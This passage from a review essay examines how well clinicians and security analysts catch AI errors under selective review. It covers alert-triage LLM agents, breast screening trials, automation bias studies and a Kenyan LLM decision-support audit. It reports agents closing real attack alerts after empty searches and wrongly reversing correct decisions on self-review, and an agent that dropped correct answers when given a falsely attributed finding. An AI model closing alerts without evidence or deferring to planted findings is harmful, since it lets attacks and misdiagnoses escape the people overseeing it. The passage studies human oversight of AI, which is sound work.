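The fall in detection also follows almost directly from the set-up. Analysts in the simulation can reject alerts but cannot find attacks that the detectors missed, so review can never raise detection. The automatic response to unreviewed alerts always succeeds in the simulation, whereas many real SOCs leave those alerts in a queue. The conclusion reverses if an unreviewed alert counts as a missed attack, because 12% review then catches only about 11% of attacks and full review catches 88.5%.

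Other assumptions affect the results less. The simulation has analysts pick alerts at random, although a real team would start with the most suspicious. It keeps their accuracy at 90% however many alerts they handle, which favors full review. It also assumes that the detectors fail independently, although a skilled attacker may evade several at once. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, and they chose the detectors' characteristics for illustration instead of measuring them in a working SOC. The simulation is most useful as a reminder to decide what happens by default to an output that nobody checks.

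### Handing doubtful cases to clinicians

Under selective prediction, an AI tool shows its prediction when doing so is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. People who design such tools usually estimate the benefit from old records by combining the AI's accuracy on cases where it would show a prediction with clinicians' unaided accuracy on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who know a prediction was withheld will behave like clinicians who never had an AI.

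*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Heart failure, pneumonia and COPD (a chronic lung disease) often cause it, alone or together. The standard treatment is intravenous diuretics for heart failure, antibiotics for pneumonia and steroids for COPD, so clinicians made three decisions for each patient.

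Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions, which were scores from 0 to 100 for each disease. The remaining 134 saw a version that withheld the predictions likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that this version withheld.

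The main results cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42% when the AI withheld its prediction. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

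Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot determine from their study which is right. Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the disease was absent. They may also have given too much weight to the diseases that did have a score, because those came to mind more easily. For example, if a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI gives a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia, the doctor might prescribe a diuretic but not an antibiotic. Clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this evidently didn't prevent the problem.

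Experience with decision support tools may help clinicians when an AI withholds its prediction. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used one. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

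A real tool would probably be worse at deciding what to hide than the one in this study, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones (about 11% of those hidden). Everyone did the cases without AI first, so some of the rise in missed treatments could come from being more tired or hurried in the later cases. Clinicians may also take more care with real patients than with an online survey.

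Even so, a hospital using the standard method would have forecast a missed-treatment rate of 31% on the withheld decisions, but the clinicians' actual rate was 42%. The hospital should measure how clinicians perform when the AI withholds an output before relying on them to make those decisions. It could also test hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

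### Letting an AI agent close security alerts

In a SOC, the equivalent of selective review is an AI agent that investigates each alert, closes the harmless ones and escalates the rest. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well LLM agents do this. The researchers replayed recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario through working monitoring software, which raised alerts about both the attack and routine activity. The agent receives one alert and decides what else to look up, such as other alerts from the same computer or a user's recent activity. It then closes or escalates the alert, and the researchers compare its decision with a hidden label. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belong to the attack.

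They first tried five common designs, all with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine criticizes its own decision and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes itself checking questions, answers them and then revises.

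The simplest design did best, but it still wrongly closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and wrongly closed 158.

The investigation records show that agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it may only mean that they searched in the wrong place. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Agents also put no more effort into closing an alert than into escalating it, even though nobody else will check a closed alert.

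Self-review made the agent's decisions less accurate. With Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and replacing 79 right ones with wrong ones. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and got 132 wrong that had been right. In most of the Self-Refine changes, the agent had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Asking an agent to review its own decisions is therefore a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

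Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these weaknesses. It splits the work among four components:

1. The Strategist, an LLM agent, asks for up to five searches. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and enters every result in a shared record that no agent can overwrite. The record distinguishes an empty search from a failed one.
2. The Strategist commits to a decision and cites the evidence for it.
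3. The Adversary, another LLM agent, sees the decision and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing information that could change the decision.
4. The Judge, also an LLM agent, makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or a search thorough enough to justify closing.

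In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary found that all the logins came from one internal address with no failed attempts, which is typical of a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert. A rule that sent only low-confidence decisions for review would have missed the Strategist's mistake.

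The published rates for the full sample convert into these counts:

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed unseen | 91 | 7 |
| Attack alerts sent to analysts | 134 | 218 |
| Harmless alerts sent to analysts | 1 | 12 |
| All alerts sent to analysts | 135 | 230 |

AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts. Of the 95 extra alerts analysts would receive, 84 belonged to the attack. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with about 2 cents for Direct-Prompt, or roughly $116 more over the whole sample.

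The stricter standard for closing alerts probably explains most of the drop in misses, and the debate between agents explains little. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. So the Strategist had already spotted all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught. The Strategist's instructions describe closing as the higher-stakes decision and require other searches when the first ones find nothing. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist working alone missed four, the same number as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. The other agents reduced its false alarms from five to one. A SOC on a tight budget could start with the Strategist's instructions and add the other agents later.

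The test is easier than it looks because two kinds of web-server alert account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample is of either kind. A one-line rule that flagged both kinds would catch those 220 with no false alarms and so beat AIDA. The rule would fail on a live network, where broken links and faulty software also set off such alerts. Of the other five attack alerts, three were about scans for open services and two were about an attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but a SOC should not assume that the 3.1% applies to the later and more dangerous stages of an attack.

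Analysts can also fail to recognize a real attack when they receive the alert. If they confirm 90% of real attacks, as in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, about 29 of the 225 attack alerts don't end in a correct decision. Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts use AIDA's record of an investigation.

### The workload when attacks are rarer

Attack alerts make up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample, far more than most SOCs see. AIDA escalated 96.9% of attack alerts and about 1.2% of harmless ones. If those percentages stay the same, 10,000 alerts would produce the following workloads at other attack rates.

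| Share of alerts that are attacks | Alerts sent to analysts | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 1,840 | 95% |
| 1% | about 213 | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 127 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01% | about 118 | 1 in 122 |

The total falls steeply at first and then levels off, because false alarms come from the harmless alerts, which always number nearly 10,000. A SOC with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in one of the surveys described earlier, would send its analysts about 51. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person roughly a working day. But at the lowest rate in the table, the analyst would find a real attack only about once every two or three days and would spend the rest of the time confirming that nothing was wrong, which makes it hard to stay alert.

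Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second scenario in which 20 of 337 alerts, or 5.9%, belonged to an attack. It escalated 21 alerts, 19 of them from the attack, so analysts would have received 6.2% of all alerts instead of 18.4%. For the one attack alert that AIDA missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the decision based on the same incomplete evidence.

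The workload also depends heavily on the model. On the smaller test, the open model Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS 120B caught only 33 of the attacks. A SOC that changes its model should repeat the measurement before it lets the new model close alerts, and it should keep checking a sample of the closed alerts.

### Letting AI decide which scans get a second reader

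The evidence from breast screening is much stronger, because researchers have tested selective review on real patients in a large randomized trial. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists.

In a breast screening trial, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader in the trial's interim results. Reading 90% of scans once and 10% twice takes 1.1 readings per woman, 45% fewer than reading every scan twice. The measured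 reduction over the whole trial was 44.2%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Interval cancers are the closest measure of missed cases in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

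| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cutting the total number of readings by nearly half did not lead to noticeably more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. AI-supported reading met that standard, with a rate 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). AusDoc's headline suggests that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, but the result does not establish that.

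The gain in sensitivity with AI comes mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, and only a little from the 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as the missed ones, so screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 of 6.76 without. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones that the next screening round would have caught, and others may never have harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

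MASAI tested reader allocation and the highlighting of suspicious areas together, so its results don't show the separate effect of each. A hospital that copied the allocation without the highlighting could get worse results. A radiologist also read every scan in the trial, which is much more cautious than letting an agent close security alerts that no person has seen.

Some researchers want to go further and have radiologists skip the scans that AI rates low-risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, in which radiologists did not read the two-thirds of scans that AI rated low-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans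 that the AI rated high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that it actually found. Whether missing those cancers is acceptable depends on what radiologists would do with the time they save, which a country with too few radiologists might use to screen more women.

The EDITH trial in England is directly comparing two ways of using AI in breast cancer screening. The trial, which has begun recruiting according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), will invite nearly 700,000 women. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. In the standard arm, two experts read the scans. In another, AI replaces the second expert and looks for cancers that the first one missed. In the third,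 AI reads the scans first, and its score determines whether they are then read by one or two experts, who can see the score.

EDITH also prevents a single radiologist from dismissing a scan in the third arm when the AI rates cancer as very likely. These scans always go to arbitration, where another expert or a panel makes the final decision. The researchers will record how many scans go to arbitration, how readers behave, how many cancers they find and how many women they recall for more tests. They plan their main analysis for the end of the four-year trial, before they have the interval-cancer rates, so they will know how many extra cancers were found well before they know how many were missed.

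## How often reviewers catch AI errors

Published values of $d$, the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, vary widely. In one trial, doctors removed 82% of the unsupported statements that an AI had added to discharge summaries. In an older experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### Two forms of automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. It leads reviewers to make two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as sending a healthy woman for a biopsy because software rated her scan as suspicious. An omission error is missing a problem that the software did not flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) credits the distinction to Mosier and colleagues. Omissions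 in the NOHARM benchmark are different because the AI makes them, not the reviewer.

The best-known measurement of commission errors dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

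| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that the AI had labelled wrongly. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in clinics, because real screening products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. They also had suggestions for every scan, so part of each gap in accuracy between scans with right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right suggestions helped them.

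People may have the same trouble catching any confident adviser's errors. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

There is less evidence on omission errors. In one study, ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers using AI can miss cancers they would have found without it.

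AI errors can mislead clinicians even after training. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received LLM advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much the training helped.

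### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers real consultations at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. Clinicians could click a button in the patient's record to send their notes to the LLM GPT-4o and receive suggestions about diagnosis, tests and treatment. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 consultations from a random sample of those between July and September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the most detailed advice. The panel compared the clinician's draft, the AI's advice and the final record.

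The panel judged that 99% of the AI's responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67 cases (58%). They did not act on it in the other 48. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases). Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

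The 42% catch rate in the earlier cost example comes from the 48 cases, but clinicians may not have noticed an error in all of them. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all the consultations, so in some of the 48 they probably ignored the advice altogether.

The 67 cases also need careful interpretation. Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 recommendations that the panel had called major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls, and that one panel member had contributed ten of them. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's draft. A clinician who then left the draft unchanged could count as having adopted harmful advice. The 58% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the AI's errors ended up in the record, but it overstates how often the AI caused a clinician to make a new mistake.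 *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the same data as evidence that clinicians did not reliably catch the AI's failures, and that conclusion holds whether the AI introduced an error or endorsed one already in the draft.

The clinicians' own drafts contained far more risks than the AI's advice did. The panel had safety concerns about 547 drafts (37%) and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 of them. After receiving the AI's advice, clinicians removed the risk fully in 67 cases and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but the detailed results give this split.) In 420 cases, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan, even though the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of them.

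Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. The two percentages are hard to compare because following beneficial advice usually meant changing a risky plan, while following harmful advice sometimes meant leaving a plan as it was. The difference may therefore not reflect a preference for harmful advice.

Unused good advice can raise the cost of review. The earlier example assumed that reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of right outputs. If the 362 cases count as overturned, the share is about 27% of the 1,354 responses without harmful advice. If each overturned output again costs a hypothetical €100, review would save money only if an average error cost more than about €900, instead of €210. This does not show that the clinics could do without clinicians, who also examine the patients.

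The study had no control group, and clinicians chose when to ask for advice, perhaps more often in difficult cases. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, so the 7.8% figure is a poor guide to how often current models give harmful advice.

### Errors in AI-written notes

A clinician who signs a note has often just seen the patient, which makes some kinds of error easier to catch. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM. Of the 117 cases in the final analysis, 58 had AI drafts, and clinicians edited 48 of those before signing.

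The reviewers removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice an invented symptom, whereas a wrong expansion may still make sense in the sentence. The Kenyan tool also made this kind of mistake. In one consultation, it expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". That error would be hard to overlook, but most wrong expansions are probably less startling.

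The overall catch rate in the discharge trial was 24 out of 44 errors, or 55%, but this combines two kinds of error and is not representative of either. The share of drafts that clinicians edited, 83%, is even less informative, because a clinician who edits one sentence may not have checked the others.

None of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so there could still have been none even if the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-assisted records were as high as about 5%.

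A low edit rate can also make AI-written summaries look more accurate than they are. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

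Summaries of a patient's whole record are harder to check than a note about one visit. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summarizing tool in Epic's widely used record system, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 short statements and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. The average summary had about 60 statements, about seven of them flagged. Checking all 60 against the record would take ten minutes at ten seconds each, and a reader without time to check them all would not know which seven to look up.

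The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of statements, but that figure comes from only five summaries. The tool used an average of just 5.8% of a patient's notes, which Yesil Science emphasizes, but this does not prove that a summary left out anything important, because hospital notes are repetitive. When the researchers generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. This is a bigger problem for reviewers, because a doctor who has carefully checked one summary can't assume that the next one for the same patient is right.

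The study of IP Insights counted the AI's errors but did not count how many of them clinicians caught. It found that 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the output with little checking.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination could have changed a patient's treatment, because the summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". The comments include only errors that the physicians noticed, so the true number of omissions may be higher.

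### Low rates in pathology

Two studies of pathologists seem to show that automation bias is fairly rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates two weeks later. The researchers found an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other medical fields.

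Their measure counts only cases in which an expert was right alone and became wrong after bad advice. It leaves out experts who were already wrong and whom the AI confirmed in their mistake. It also treats an answer as either right or wrong, although an estimate can move part of the way towards a bad suggestion. A common measure of that movement is the weight of advice:

$$\frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumor cells, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the errors from automation bias larger, but it did not make automation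 bias more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

In the other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, with four weeks between the two rounds. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. A pathologist was right alone but wrong with the AI in only 32 pairs (0.6%).

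The 0.6% sounds like excellent resistance to bad advice, but the pathologists received very little bad advice to resist. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings. In those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer 93 times and was right 26 times. The same trial therefore supports several very different percentages:

- A diagnosis went from right to wrong with the AI in 0.6% of all readings (32 of 5,264).
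- It did so by matching a wrong AI answer in 0.2% of all readings (12 of 5,264).
- When the AI was wrong, the pathologist ended up with the same wrong answer 77.5% of the time (93 of 120).
- When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, the pathologist switched to the AI's answer at least 31% of the time (12 of at most 39).

In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so at most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right. Pathologists changed 12 of those correct diagnoses to the AI's wrong answer.

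Most of the uncaught errors in this trial were thus in cases that the pathologists also got wrong without help. A reviewer who cannot make a diagnosis alone is unlikely to recognize when the AI has made the wrong one. The pathologists lost more accuracy by disagreeing with the AI when it was right than by missing its errors. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings and the pathologists in 91.7%, so they gave a wrong diagnosis around 350 times when the AI had given the right one.

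### Why the figures differ so much

The table puts the studies on a common scale, which removes some of the confusion. It shows how often the AI was wrong, how often the final answer was still wrong (or, in Kenya, how often the harmful advice got at least partly into the record), and the number of such failures per 1,000 outputs.

| Setting | AI wrong | Wrong outputs that got through | Failures per 1,000 outputs |
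|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 80% | 241 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 55% | 164 |
| Kenyan clinics | 7.8% | 58% | 46 |
| Lung pathology | 2.3% | 78% | 18 |

The number of failures falls mainly because the AI was wrong less often. The lung pathologists let through about the same share of wrong outputs as the inexperienced radiologists. The errors missed in the lung trial made up 0.6% of all outputs but 77.5% of wrong outputs, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully quote very different figures. To estimate $d$, a team needs to divide by the number of wrong AI outputs, because dividing by all outputs mixes the reviewers' skill with the AI's quality.

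None of these studies tested whether the same reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer. Reviewers plausibly would, because someone who has just seen 200 correct answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

The task also matters, and Sánchez suggests that reviewers benefit most when an output is easy to check. During a colonoscopy, software marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor can check it by looking. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking an LLM's diagnosis, however, can take as much thought as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test the reason for these results, so Sánchez's explanation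 is still a hypothesis.

Expertise protected reviewers against wrong advice in the mammography and tumor-cell experiments, but it may not protect them against omission errors. Roy and colleagues cite an older analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, in which computer-aided detection software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Skilled readers may lose more sensitivity because they would have found more of the unflagged cancers on their own.

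### Can clinicians guarantee safety?

Given these catch rates, some doctors argue that their profession should not be the final check on AI errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give the example of a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI flags probable cancer. Accepting the AI's finding could lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and possible liability if the AI was right. They argue that relying on clinician review assumes clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex software while caring for patients. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance and recommend designs that support it.

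Even careful reviewers can't detect some AI failures by checking one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can judge whether that patient has sepsis, but can't tell what share of sepsis cases the model misses, because missed cases produce no alert.

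Reviewers may also lose skill as they come to rely on AI. In the three months before four Polish centers introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that tests its reviewers only when it installs a tool will overestimate their ability later.

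An AI that replaces a human reviewer can also defer to wrong findings. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents 20 radiology questions and then gave them a false finding. The agent based on Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but only one when it came from a software tool. The pilot was very small, and the format of the finding changed along with its supposed source.

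The main counterargument is that clinicians also make mistakes without AI, so care with AI should be compared with care without it. In the Kenyan review, harmful advice reached 67 final records, but AI advice reduced a risk in 118 drafts. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found that clinicians with LLM help were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis. In the lung trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with AI and 32 went from right to wrong. A hospital that rejected the lung tool because pathologists caught only 22% of its errors would get more diagnoses wrong than if it used the tool.

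That is a good reason to use a helpful tool, but it doesn't make the clinician's signature a dependable check. Once a hospital has decided to use AI, it has to choose between weak safeguards and better ones, and being better than nothing is a low standard for that choice. An average improvement also doesn't help a patient who would have been diagnosed correctly without the AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that doctors should not have to guarantee the safety of tools whose errors they often cannot see. Hospitals can accept that and still use the tools, provided they measure the errors that get past review and make someone other than the reviewer responsible for reducing them.

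### Security analysts

Very little comparable evidence exists on security analysts. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulation that analysts were 90% accurate, and Tsegai and colleagues tested their alert-triage agent without any analysts. The most useful study would give analysts a known number of wrong AI decisions and count how many they caught.

Such studies are harder to do in security. A hospital can compare a reading with a later biopsy, but a SOC may never learn that an alert it closed was part of an attack. The clinical percentages may not carry over either. Analysts see so many false alarms that they may dismiss the machine's warnings too quickly, rather than accept them too readily. They could still miss an attack if an AI has wrongly closed the alert. Unlike a tumor, an attacker can also plant evidence that makes a wrong verdict look sensible.

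Until a security team has measured how often its own analysts catch attacks, it should try a wide range of catch rates in its cost estimates. In the earlier example of one attack among 19,000 unflagged alerts, the €226,000 threshold falls to about €119,000 if analysts catch 80% of attacks instead of 42%, and rises to about €475,000 if they catch 20%.

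## Designs that help reviewers see errors

If reviewers miss too many errors, a hospital or security team can change what the software shows them and when. Common designs include asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer, adding explanations, and displaying a confidence score. Researchers have tested several of these, and some of the most intuitive have helped little.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

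People who see an AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. This should not happen if they commit to their own answer beforehand, because they can then compare the two. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with heart sounds. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. The researchers said the tool was 96% accurate, but they had edited its answers so that it correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came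 from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, about what guessing would achieve, while those who saw its answer first caught 65%. Across all 40 recordings the two groups did about equally well, so this is only weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

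The decide-first group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same in all four blocks, even with the mismatched pictures. Participants went wrong afterwards, when they gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because confidence began to fall earlier than trust. That explanation is tentative because the two ratings fell by nearly the same amount over the whole experiment (0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales), and trust varied much more from person to person, which makes an early fall harder to detect.

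Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. A real malfunction would probably be subtler than total failure. A doctor at work would have the rest of the patient's information, but less time and more distractions.

Software could detect such a failure more easily if it recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's. Suppose doctors answering yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would agree with an AI that is 90% accurate in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), but with an AI that is always wrong in only 20%. A hospital could collect these first answers for a small sample of cases and investigate when agreement drops.

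First answers also show how well clinicians do without the AI, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether review is working. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for success: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block (81% against 90%), and worse than people without the AI in the other three blocks.

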